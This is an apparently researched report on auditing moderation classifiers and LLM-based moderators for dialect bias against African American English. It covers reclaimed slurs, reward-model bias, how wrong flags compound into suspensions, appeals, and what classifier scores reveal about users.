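Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without giving users a version number to cite, so results stopped being comparable. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A dialect gap measured with Perspective in 2019 may therefore describe a model that no longer exists. From January, nobody will be able to rescore a comment with Perspective to check an old flag on an account.

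Researchers could measure Perspective's over-flagging of AAE but could not tell whether it came from the people who labelled the training data, the instructions they had or the source of the texts, because Jigsaw documented none of these. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention.

Perspective's errors could also go undetected. Developers used it to remove "toxic" text before training a language model, which removed a disproportionate amount of AAE. Some then used Perspective to evaluate the finished model. If the model had learned little AAE, or had learned to treat it as toxic, its score would not drop, because Perspective had the same bias.

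Hartmann and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no new tests of these effects. They point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors did, so another tool may have fewer known faults only because nobody could examine it.

They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, releasing record identifiers and scores but not the texts. An operator that has used Perspective should archive its scores for the operator's own audit sample before the service closes, so that it can compare the replacement with Perspective on the same texts. Changing tools does not solve the version problem, since the model behind OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest" may change while the name stays the same. Models that read a policy let the operator define harm, but Hartmann and colleagues note that people track prompt versions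 no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

### Three hundred posts with reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether these replacements handle reclaimed slurs better than Perspective does. They used 300 posts from a collection described by Chance and Pattichis (2026) in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a sexist insult). At least five members of the targeted community judged whether the use in each post was reclaimed, under the instruction to assume that the author also belonged to the community. By majority vote, they labelled about 59% of the posts reclaimed, and Chance and Chang treated the rest as derogatory.

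The audit covered four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective. They return different kinds of output, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a "derogatory" verdict from each.

| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, WildChat (general models) | Written answer | The label in the answer |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Written answer, and scores for hate and harassment | The label in the answer |
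| ShieldGemma (Google) | Probability that the text violates a written policy | Above 0.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a type of hazard | "Unsafe" |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Whether a request is harmful | "Harmful" |
| Perspective | Score for attacks on identity | Above 0.7 |

It is unclear what produced the labels in the Omni-Moderation row, because OpenAI's documentation describes a service that returns verdicts and scores, not written answers. The scores are better evidence than the labels about the service that platforms use.

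To compare the verdicts with the community's, Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the community labels 59% of the posts reclaimed and the rest derogatory, a system labels 60% reclaimed, and the two agree on 60% of all posts. If the system had assigned its labels at random at the same rate, both would say "reclaimed" for 0.60 × 0.59 = 35.4% of posts and "derogatory" for 0.40 × 0.41 = 16.4%, a total of 51.8%. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.518) ÷ (1 − 0.518), or 0.17. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

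Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A system that used each label half the time would need to agree with the community on only 65% of posts to reach 0.30. The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, for which almost every kappa was negative and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would be 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

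WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, a false positive rate of 100%. Its accuracy of 37% implies that it also missed around a tenth of the derogatory ones. It was built to check requests to chatbots, not ordinary tweets, but a platform that used it on posts would still get these results. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged most types of use alike. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of personal characteristics, which friendly use among members of a group does not do. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and gave them much the same hazard category as the derogatory uses.

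Omni-Moderation made both kinds of error. It gave many reclaimed posts raised scores for hate and harassment, and it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero for hate.

Models built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than general models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model Google built it on, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation. Operators therefore have to test the specific system they plan to use.

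### What these figures can't show

A kappa close to zero is strong evidence that a system can't tell these uses apart, but reclaimed slurs are only one part of dialect. A system that fails this test might still handle "She at the library studying" correctly, and one that passes might still flag habitual "be". The results for individual slurs are also imprecise, because with 100 posts each, a system that is right on 60 of them could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 50% and 70%.

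The table's last column also depends on how the outputs are mapped, and Chance and Chang acknowledge that their mapping is a simplification. An "unsafe" verdict does not mean that a slur is derogatory, and a platform that bans certain words in all contexts would want them flagged.

The community members were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so, which may explain some of the disagreement. Platforms rarely know who the author is. Giving a model that information might help it recognise reclaimed slurs, but the platform would have to collect or guess users' ethnicity or sexuality. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to take account of who is speaking, and they recognise that this increases the personal data held about the people most at risk from it.

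The community labels are also uncertain. Chance and Pattichis found that members of the same community disagreed about reclaimed uses, and they question whether membership alone makes someone's label a reliable standard. Finally, the general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the models an operator would choose today.

### Rewriting the policy as a remedy

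When a moderation model takes a written policy as input, the obvious way to stop it from flagging reclaimed slurs is to allow them in the policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system tested.

The gain came mostly from lower violation scores in general. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Because most posts in the test were reclaimed, flagging fewer posts of every kind raises F1. Labeling all 300 posts as reclaimed would give an F1 of about 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's F1 with the amended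 policy. The amendment also makes the system more likely to miss real abuse.

An auditor can detect this effect with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derogatory post scores higher than a randomly chosen reclaimed one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Subtracting 0.1 from every score doesn't change the order of the posts, so it doesn't change AUC. If a new policy raises F1 but not AUC, a higher threshold would have had the same effect.

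Sabadin and colleagues used AUC to test systems in eleven languages on texts that share a word but differ in purpose, such as a slur in an insult and the same slur in a sentence about fighting for rights. They compared each system, including two current guard models, with individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters. The test compared languages, not dialects, but the results suggest that a newer model can improve on average while leaving some groups no better off.

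For models that write answers, Chance and Chang replaced the basic prompt with one that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Because the new prompt added both the definitions and the assumption about the author, the experiment can't separate their effects.

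The models' explanations are not good evidence that they understood the posts. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations repeated the prompt's wording whichever label the model chose. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in the explanations for labeling a use of the n-word derogatory. An auditor should judge the new policy by its error rates, not by how convincing the explanations sound.

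### Newer models and better pairs

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* is the closest test of how recent models handle dialect. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Besides the gap in "toxic" answers, all 19 models labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by 15.3 percentage points on average, although the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

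Auditors should vary the dialect and not just the writer's name, because the same study found a penalty for AAE that swapping names alone would have missed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, when the texts differed only in the name. When the texts differed in dialect, all 19 rated the AAE writer as less hireable, by 30.5 points.

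An audit also needs to cover refusals. In the dialect test, the three Gemini models gave usable answers to only 75–80% of the questions because they refused some questions about negative traits, and the study left those refusals out. On a live platform, a post that the model refuses to judge must still be published, blocked or sent to a person. If a model refuses AAE posts more often than other posts, those refusals are part of the dialect gap.

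No published test of current models appears to apply a platform's own policy to one post at a time, using matched pairs that AAE speakers have labelled for offence. An auditor running such a test should check ready-made pairs before using them. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a set of 2,019 pairs in which crowd workers had rewritten AAE tweets in standard English. The workers had to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons, so the standard versions are also more formal. They were supposed to keep most swear words, but in more than 10% of the pairs the AAE version contained more of them.

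Harvey and colleagues recommend generating new texts with a tool that applies documented dialect features to a message. The tool leaves swearing and punctuation unchanged, but its rule-based text can sound unnatural. Auditors could sensibly start with harmless messages from the platform, apply the features, and ask AAE speakers to correct the results without changing the swear words, punctuation or emoticons.

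### Dialect bias in reward models

A general-purpose chatbot can become biased against a dialect during the final stage of its training. Developers typically ask people to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. If the reward model is bad at judging AAE, the chatbot will be trained on poor scores for that dialect, and a platform that uses the chatbot as a moderator may have the same problem.

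In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted all the texts into AAE using rules, then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Errors like this would teach a chatbot to treat the same request differently depending on its dialect.

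It is less clear whether reward models score AAE lower because of the dialect itself. All 17 models scored the converted AAE answers lower than the standard ones, and all preferred a standard reply when the prompt was in AAE. But on 2,365 human-written pairs, six models preferred the standard version, nine preferred the AAE version, and two showed no significant preference. Both sets of texts have weaknesses. AAE-speaking students rated part of the conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may reflect odd wording. Most of the human-written pairs come from the collection that Harvey and colleagues criticised, and the pairs had no prompts.

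Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found smaller and less consistent differences in ten reward models. Yang kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question, so a fair model should have given both versions the same score. Eight of the ten scored them differently, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. Questions about algorithms scored higher in standard English, while those about logic and planning scored slightly higher in AAE. In one family of models, further training reversed the preference. These results make a uniform penalty for AAE unlikely, but they are compatible with the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues found, since a model can judge AAE less accurately without scoring it lower overall.

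In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models with rewards for features of Australian, Indian and Northern British English. The training visibly changed the dialect in which the models wrote but barely changed their scores on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checked only the benchmarks could miss such a change. The rewards were meant to change dialect, however, so the study does not show that ordinary training suppresses dialect.

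None of these three studies measured how often a moderator flags posts, so the link from reward models to wrong flags is plausible but untested. An auditor can still find a gap by testing the finished moderator with matched pairs, whatever the cause. Testing the reward model is mainly useful to a developer who has found a gap and wants to know where it came from.

### An audit routine

Much of the earlier method still applies, including matched pairs, a random sample of real messages, and labels from people who know the dialect. A moderator that reads a policy also needs the following checks.

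1. *Record the exact system.* The auditor should save the model's name and dated version, the full prompt, the threshold, the settings and the date. If the supplier offers only a name like "omni-moderation-latest", the operator can keep a few hundred fixed texts and rescore them every week. A change in their scores means that the model has changed and that the audit needs repeating.
2. *Run every text several times.* Suppose a model flags the AAE version of a message in 60% of runs and the standard version in 30%. A single run has a 46% chance of showing no difference between the two and a 12% chance of showing the gap the wrong way round. The auditor should average the runs for each text before comparing dialects, because ten runs of one message are still evidence about one message. Some models give nearly identical answers every time, which shows that they are consistent but not that they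 are right.
3. *Reword the policy without changing its meaning.* Chance and Chang cite research in which differences as small as capitalization and punctuation changed a model's performance. With 200 pairs, four wordings and five runs each, the auditor needs 8,000 verdicts. The report should give the dialect gap for each wording, not only for the best one.
4. *Test real changes to the policy separately.* The auditor should compare the false positive rate, the false negative rate and AUC before and after an amendment, on texts that include genuine abuse in AAE. The final check should use texts that nobody consulted while writing the amendment.
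5. *Vary the account details.* If the prompt includes a username, biography or country, the auditor should score the same posts with those details removed and with invented ones that suggest different groups. If the verdicts change, the model is judging the writer as well as the post.
6. *Count refusals and unreadable answers.* The auditor should report them by dialect, along with what the platform does with the post in each case.

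## Working out what repeated errors do to a user's record

The audits described so far give error rates for single messages, but platforms usually suspend people only after several flags. An auditor therefore also has to work out how many harmless writers in each dialect would collect enough wrong flags to be suspended, because a modest gap in error rates per message can become a large gap in wrongful suspensions.

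### From wrong flags to sanctions

Suppose a platform suspends any account with five flags, and every user writes 20 posts, all inoffensive. On GeoOLID, classifiers wrongly flagged 9.2% of tweets in Standard American English and 15.4% of those in African American English (AAE). At those rates, 20 posts bring an average of 1.8 wrong flags for someone who writes only in the standard variety and 3.1 for someone who writes only in AAE. Both averages are below five, so the platform suspends only the unlucky users. If errors are independent, so that a wrong flag on one post does not change the chance of one on the next, the chance of exactly k wrong flags is

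C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the false positive rate and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 20. At 9.2%, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four wrong flags are 14.5%, 29.4%, 28.3%, 17.2% and 7.4%. These add up to 96.8%, so the platform suspends the other 3.2% of users. At 15.4%, it suspends 18.4%. An AAE writer is 1.7 times as likely to get a wrong flag on each post, but nearly six times as likely to lose the account.

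Few people write everything in one dialect. If each post has a one-in-four chance of being in AAE, the average false positive rate is 0.75 × 9.2% + 0.25 × 15.4%, or 10.75%, and the platform suspends 5.6% of these users. That is still almost twice the suspension rate for people who write only in the standard variety.

Both rates would probably be lower on ordinary posts. With rates of 3% and 5%, which have the same ratio, the platform would suspend about 260 of every million harmless standard writers and 2,600 of every million harmless AAE writers. Far fewer users would be suspended than at the higher rates, but the ratio between the two groups' suspension rates would grow to about ten. An auditor should therefore report both the share of harmless users the rule would sanction and the ratio between dialects.

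### When errors cluster on one writer

Errors on one person's posts are unlikely to be independent, because people repeat themselves. If a classifier always flags a phrase that someone uses in a quarter of their posts, that person is certain to reach five flags in 20 posts. Another AAE writer who never uses the phrase may get no flags.

The table compares independent errors with clustered ones. The clustered case uses the beta-binomial, a standard model in which error rates vary from writer to writer around the average. The correlation between errors on the same writer's posts is 0.2, the figure used earlier for sample sizes.

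| Posts in AAE | Average false positive rate | Suspended if errors are independent | Suspended if errors cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| One in four, on average | 10.75% | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| All | 15.4% | 18.4% | 26.5% |

The total number of wrong flags is the same in both columns, but clustering concentrates them on fewer people. The share of AAE writers with no wrong flags rises from 3.5% to about 30%, while more of the others get more than five. Clustering also narrows the ratio between the dialects from nearly six to less than two, because many standard-dialect writers now also have a phrase that gets wrongly flagged. If a single flag led to suspension, clustering would instead reduce suspensions.

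There is some weak direct evidence on how errors vary between writers. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (HSD stands for hate speech detection), trained BERT classifiers on Reddit comments and tweets and calculated a false positive rate for each author. For the 25 most active Reddit users, the rate averaged 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points. The researchers take such a spread as a sign that the classifier responds to an author's style.

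The test, however, used only a fifth of these users' comments, which leaves about six harmless comments per person, so few that chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. The spread was wider among ten Twitter users, at 20.8 points, but seven of them had written only 197 tweets between them. An auditor needs many more posts from each writer to detect clustering. With 50 harmless posts per writer and an average error rate of 9.2%, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to about 13.

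The auditor can avoid the modelling by replaying real histories. The auditor can draw a sample of accounts with the names removed and take 20 consecutive posts from each. People who know the dialect then set aside the offensive posts, and the auditor counts how many accounts would still reach the limit on the remaining posts. Lwowski and colleagues suggest recruiting real people, asking how they identify, and measuring how well the models work for them. Volunteers who agreed to share their posts would let an auditor run the replay without guessing anyone's dialect.

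### Strike counts and reputation scores

The simplest way to turn flags into a judgement about a person is to count them. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike on a Facebook account brings a warning, and two to six strikes temporarily block the user from specific features, such as posting in groups. Seven strikes bring a one-day ban on posting, eight a three-day ban, nine a seven-day ban, and ten or more a 30-day ban. Meta disables accounts that continue to break the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions.

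A flag does not always lead to a strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company first removes a post and then decides whether to apply a strike, depending on the post's severity, context and date. It may also count several posts as one strike if it removes them together. If moderators check each flag before a removal, far fewer wrong flags become strikes. If the classifier can trigger removals on its own, every wrong flag could become a strike. In that worst case, if errors are independent and each user writes 20 harmless posts, 0.15% of standard writers and 2.5% of AAE writers would reach seven strikes. A higher strike limit protects most people in both groups but increases the ratio between the shares who reach it.

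A platform can also penalise a post without adding a strike, so an auditor who looks only at strikes would miss some penalties. According to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024), Meta normally hides a post if its systems are 80% certain that it is "hostile speech". The article also reports complaints that Instagram hid comments made up only of Palestinian flag emojis. The reporting shows that a score can affect what other people see, but not that dialect caused any of the errors.

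A reputation score usually depends on the share of a person's posts that the operator considers abusive, or on a weighted total. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) describes a research version in which a team working with comments from a Greek news site put people with more than ten comments into three classes: "red" if at least 66% of their comments were abusive, "yellow" for 33% to 66%, and "green" below 33%.

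Judging users by the share of their posts that are flagged, rather than by the number of flags, is safer for prolific writers, provided that the operator also sets a minimum number of posts. Someone who writes 60 harmless posts at a false positive rate of 15.4% has a 96% chance of collecting at least five flags, but well under a 1% chance of having a third of the posts flagged. Using the share does not help people whose favourite phrases trigger the classifier, since their share of flagged posts stays high however much they write.

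### Author history as an input to the classifier

Some classifiers use information about the author as well as the text. Mishra and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook, reviewed these methods. The simplest add traits such as age or gender. Others build a numerical profile of each user from past comments or from connections such as followers. The table gives some of the gains that the original researchers reported.

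| Information about the author | Test data | Measure | Text only | With author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 | 73.89% | 73.93% |
| A learned profile of each user | Greek news comments | AUC | 79.24% | 80.71% |
| Recent tweets, and similar tweets by others | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| Follower network | Waseem and Hovy's tweets, sexism only | F1 | 72.09% | 82.75% |

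The larger gains come from Waseem and Hovy's collection, where three accounts wrote most of the abusive tweets. A model given information about the author can do well on it by recognising those accounts. Mishra and colleagues warn about this general problem, which they call comment distribution bias. They also warn against datasets that include only a user's abusive comments, because a model can then learn to associate the person with abuse. The gain on the Greek comments is smaller, at 1.5 percentage points of AUC.

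The argument for using author information is that the same words can mean different things from different people. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a comment blaming a car accident on women's driving, which could be a woman joking about herself or a man insulting women. They also argue that the n-word is easier to interpret if one knows the ethnicity of the writer and of the person addressed. If the information is accurate, it could prevent the errors that AAE writers suffer from.

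But Mishra and colleagues warn that a classifier that relies on gender or race may come to label all comments from one group as abusive, or all as harmless. Data on personal traits may also be missing or false. Users who notice that a classifier is quick to penalise a community can exploit this by reporting that community's harmless comments. User profiles also contain a lot of personal information, so publishing them could expose people. For these reasons Mishra and colleagues prefer methods that use author information to judge a comment over methods that label the person, since a label could keep someone out of even a conciliatory conversation.

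A user's history is evidence about the person if human moderators have confirmed the earlier abuse. If it consists of the classifier's own flags, the model uses its earlier mistakes as evidence for new ones. Suppose each stored flag raises the chance of a wrong flag on the next harmless post by 2 percentage points. The share of users with at least five flags after 20 posts then rises from 3.2% to 10.2% if the starting error rate is 9.2%, and from 18.4% to 33.0% if it is 15.4%. The 2-point increase is invented, but an auditor can measure the real one by scoring the same harmless posts twice, once with a clean history and once with five earlier flags.

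### Models that label whole accounts

A model can also classify a whole account instead of individual posts. The best-documented test of this is a 2021 competition run by PAN, a series of text analysis contests. In *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021*, Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues (2021) describe looking for "potential haters" by searching for hateful words, mostly about women or immigrants, and by exploring the networks of people whom the press or other reports had named as haters. They then labelled the tweets in these people's timelines by hand, and counted anyone with more than ten hateful tweets as "keen to spread hate speech".

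The data covered 300 authors in English and 300 in Spanish, with 200 tweets from each. Half the authors in each language were hate speech spreaders. Teams trained their systems on 200 authors per language and submitted software to label the other 100. The winning team, out of 66, averaged 79% accuracy across the two languages.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy of a simple baseline that counts character sequences | 69% | 83% |
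| Other authors wrongly labelled as spreaders (all teams) | 39.2% | 28.1% |
| Spreaders missed (all teams) | 34.2% | 16.9% |

With 100 test authors, each accuracy has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the best systems may not really be better than the baseline. The baseline uses only spelling and vocabulary, which also vary by dialect. The overview gives no error rates by dialect, so we can't tell from the contest whether the systems flagged users of any variety of English or Spanish too often.

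Rangel and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to identify likely spreaders of hate speech "with high precision", meaning that most people labelled as spreaders really are. But the contest measured accuracy on a balanced sample, not precision. If 500 of 10,000 Spanish-speaking users spread hate speech and the best system is wrong about 15% of the people in each class, it would find 425 of the spreaders and wrongly label 1,425 other people. More than three-quarters of its spreader labels would be false. Rangel and colleagues also point out that false positives outnumbered false negatives and that wrong labels could have ethical or legal consequences.

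The test was probably also easier than real use. PAN's *Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter 2021* (2021) describes the comparison group as users who, as far as the organisers knew, had never shared hate speech. Users with one to ten hateful tweets would therefore fit neither class, but a platform would still have to judge them.

The rule of more than ten tweets in 200 also depends on people reading the tweets. If an operator replaced the readers with a message classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in another, then among users who posted nothing offensive, about 4% in the first dialect and 42% in the second would exceed the limit over 200 posts.

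### Screening by employers and immigration authorities

Flags and scores could also affect users' lives outside the platform. Some background-check firms review job applicants' public posts, and the United States has asked most visa applicants for their social media account names since 2019. An employer or official who ran an offensive language classifier on those posts would usually have more than 20 messages to check. Someone with 1,000 harmless posts would get about 30 wrong flags at a false positive rate of 3%, and about 50 at 5%.

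For both kinds of screening, harm from dialect errors is only suspected. Reviewing an applicant's posts does not require a classifier, and collecting account names does not show that anyone scores the posts for offence. Goswami and colleagues write that offensive language models can marginalise speakers of minority dialects, and that linking language features to outside data enables profiling and discrimination. They base this on a review of other research and did not measure these harms in any screening system.

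There is evidence against a related use, inferring what kind of person wrote an abusive text. In *Too good to be true?*, van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) tried to predict writers' personality, age and gender from abusive and ordinary language. They classified gender correctly 70% of the time and predicted age with an error of about ten years. These results were worse than in earlier work on other kinds of text, and the researchers urge caution about using such predictions to assess threats. They did not test for dialect.

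An auditor of a screening system should first ask whether it scores posts for offence, and then whether the scores come from the platform or from the screener's own classifier. If the screener scores public posts itself, a successful appeal to the platform does not change the screener's file on the user.

### Evidence on sanctions by group

A few sources compare how often platforms sanction different groups, but none isolates dialect. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Among Black participants, 16% reported that a platform had removed an account of theirs in the past year for reasons they disagreed with, compared with 10% of white participants. After adjustment for age, gender, politics and other factors, the odds were 2.5 times as high for Black participants (95% confidence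 interval 1.5 to 4.2). The survey found no significant racial difference in removals of individual posts, where a dialect gap in a message classifier should appear first.

In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people what the platforms had removed. Of 100 Black participants, 11 described content about racism or racial justice, six mentioned swearing or other language, and two mentioned a slur they had used about themselves. Dialect could have played a part in some of these cases, but the answers do not suggest that it was the main cause. The surveys also relied on people's memories and their own views of whether the removals were fair. Transgender and conservative participants also reported more account removals than others, and Haimson and colleagues found that the removed content differed greatly between the groups.

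The other evidence comes from inside Facebook. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* summarises NBC News interviews with two current employees and one former employee. They said that Instagram's automated system was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users whose activity suggested they were white. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* adds that the figure came from a test of proposed rules in mid-2019. Instagram later launched a modified version, which its researchers were not allowed to test, and the company called the original method flawed. Facebook denied ignoring the research. The employees' account bears directly on automated sanctions, but outsiders cannot check the method, and the comparison relied on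 guessing users' race from their activity.

Neither source shows how many of the sanctions were mistakes, so the objection about base rates applies here too. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* reports a study in *Nature* of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter suspended users whom the researchers classed as conservative or pro-Trump much more often than those they classed as liberal, but the first group had also shared far more misinformation. The study concerned politics and false news, so it does not explain the racial gap at Instagram, but it does show why a difference in suspensions cannot establish how many suspensions were wrong.

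To get such a count, an auditor can draw a random sample of suspended accounts, ask people who know the dialects to reread the posts behind each suspension, and calculate the share of suspensions that rested on harmless posts. The sample should include accounts whose owners never appealed. The auditor also needs a sample of harmless users to measure how often the platform suspends them, because suspended accounts alone cannot give that rate. Only the operator can supply these data, because outsiders can see little of how platforms suspend accounts (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022, *(In)visible moderation*).

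### Who sees a flag, how long it lasts and whether an appeal erases it

The auditor can trace a flag through the operator's systems by using a test account to post a harmless message that the classifier is known to flag, then recording every database, dashboard and model that receives the flag or the score. Meta shows users their violations and some of their restrictions on a page called Account Status. An operator may also keep records that users cannot see, such as raw scores, a reputation score or a list of accounts for closer monitoring. The auditor should find out which employees, automated rules and outside companies can read each record.

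How long a flag lasts determines how many posts count towards a sanction. Meta's strikes expire after one year, and for most violations Meta does not count posts more than 90 days old. YouTube's strikes expire after 90 days, but YouTube blocks posting for a week after the first strike and for two more weeks after a second within that period. In the five-flag example, suppose people write 20 posts every 90 days and flags last 90 days. If flags lasted 270 days instead, 60 posts would count. Assuming errors are independent, the share of harmless users who reach five flags would then rise from 3.2% to 66% for standard writers and from 18.4% to 96% for AAE writers. The auditor should also check whether the operator deletes the underlying score when a strike expires or only stops counting the strike.

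If Meta accepts an appeal, it restores the post and removes the strike and any restriction. Appeals can prevent many sanctions. If they removed half of all wrong flags at random, the platform in the example would suspend 0.2% of writers of standard English and 1.6% of AAE writers. But the two groups may not appeal equally often, and moderators who don't know a dialect may reject valid appeals. If appeals removed only a fifth of the wrong flags on AAE posts, the platform would suspend 9% of AAE writers. The auditor should compare how often writers of each dialect appeal and how often they win.

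Some operators also let users clear a penalty without an appeal. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a short exercise that removes a first strike, and reports that millions of users have cleared strikes this way. YouTube offers training after a first warning, and the warning then expires after 90 days. These schemes clear the penalty but do not establish whether the flag was wrong. If the operator later trains a classifier on its past removals, a harmless AAE post whose author took the lesson instead of appealing could still be labeled as abuse in the training data.

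The last check is whether a successful appeal removes the flag from everything calculated from it. After a moderator overturns the flag on the test account, the auditor can post the same new message from that account and a fresh one. If the classifier scores the test account's message higher, or that account's reputation score remains lower, the flag is still affecting the user.

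## Testing what a classifier and its scores reveal about users

Even after an operator removes every wrong flag from a user's record, the remaining data may reveal how that person writes, and so hint at their ethnicity. In a doctoral thesis, Emmery (2023) calls this latent information, meaning things that someone can infer from data collected for another purpose. An offensive language classifier can reveal latent information through the scores it returns, the numbers it computes internally, and traces of its training texts. Different people have access to each of these, so an auditor should test them separately and compare the results with what anyone could learn by reading the user's posts.

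### How much one wrong flag reveals

Suppose that 20% of a platform's inoffensive posts are in African American English (AAE), and that the classifier has the false positive rates that Lwowski and colleagues measured, 15.4% for AAE and 9.2% for the standard variety. Of every 1,000 inoffensive posts, 200 are in AAE, and the classifier wrongly flags about 31 of them. It also flags about 74 of the 800 standard posts. The chance that a wrongly flagged post is in AAE is therefore

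(0.20 × 0.154) ÷ (0.20 × 0.154 + 0.80 × 0.092) = 0.0308 ÷ 0.1044 = 29.5%

Without knowing whether a post was flagged, the best estimate of the chance that it was in AAE would have been 20%. Anyone who assumed that a flagged post was in AAE would be wrong seven times in ten. The absence of a flag is even less informative, lowering the estimate only to 18.9%.

For a given share of AAE posts, the result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The table uses a 20% share throughout and rates from three studies.

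| Source of the rates | AAE | Standard or white-aligned | Chance that a flagged post is in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lwowski and colleagues, inoffensive tweets | 15.4% | 9.2% | 29.5% |
| Davidson and colleagues, all tweets | 17.3% | 6.5% | 40.0% |
| Sap and colleagues, tweets not labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 56.3% |

The middle row includes correct flags, and the last row is based on a small number of AAE tweets. Even in the last row, the guess would be wrong more than 40% of the time.

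Five wrong flags among an account's 20 harmless posts would raise the estimate from 20% to 53%, if everyone wrote in only one dialect and the errors were independent.

Raw scores can also reveal more than flags, especially when a service returns a score for each of several categories. An auditor can measure this with AUC, here the chance that a random inoffensive AAE post scores higher than a random inoffensive one in standard English. For the flags alone, with ties counted as half, the rates from Lwowski and colleagues give an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Raw scores may give a higher AUC, and a small model that combines all the category scores may raise it further.

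Exact scores may also reveal a user's location. Lwowski and colleagues trained a model to guess which of 15 cities a tweet came from, using only the four numbers that the dialect estimator produces for each tweet. The model was right 36.6% of the time, compared with 6.8% for always naming the most common city. Average AAE scores differ little between the cities, so dialect alone probably doesn't explain the model's accuracy. People in one city may have posted the same text repeatedly, which would make that text identifiable by its four exact numbers. An auditor who runs a similar test should remove repeated texts first.

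### Probing the model's internal representation

A neural classifier converts a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its verdict from that list. To test whether the representation contains information about a trait of the author, a researcher collects the representations of many texts whose authors' traits are known and trains a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from the representations alone. If the probe predicts the trait better than chance on new texts, the representation contains information about it. This doesn't prove that the original classifier uses that information in its verdicts.

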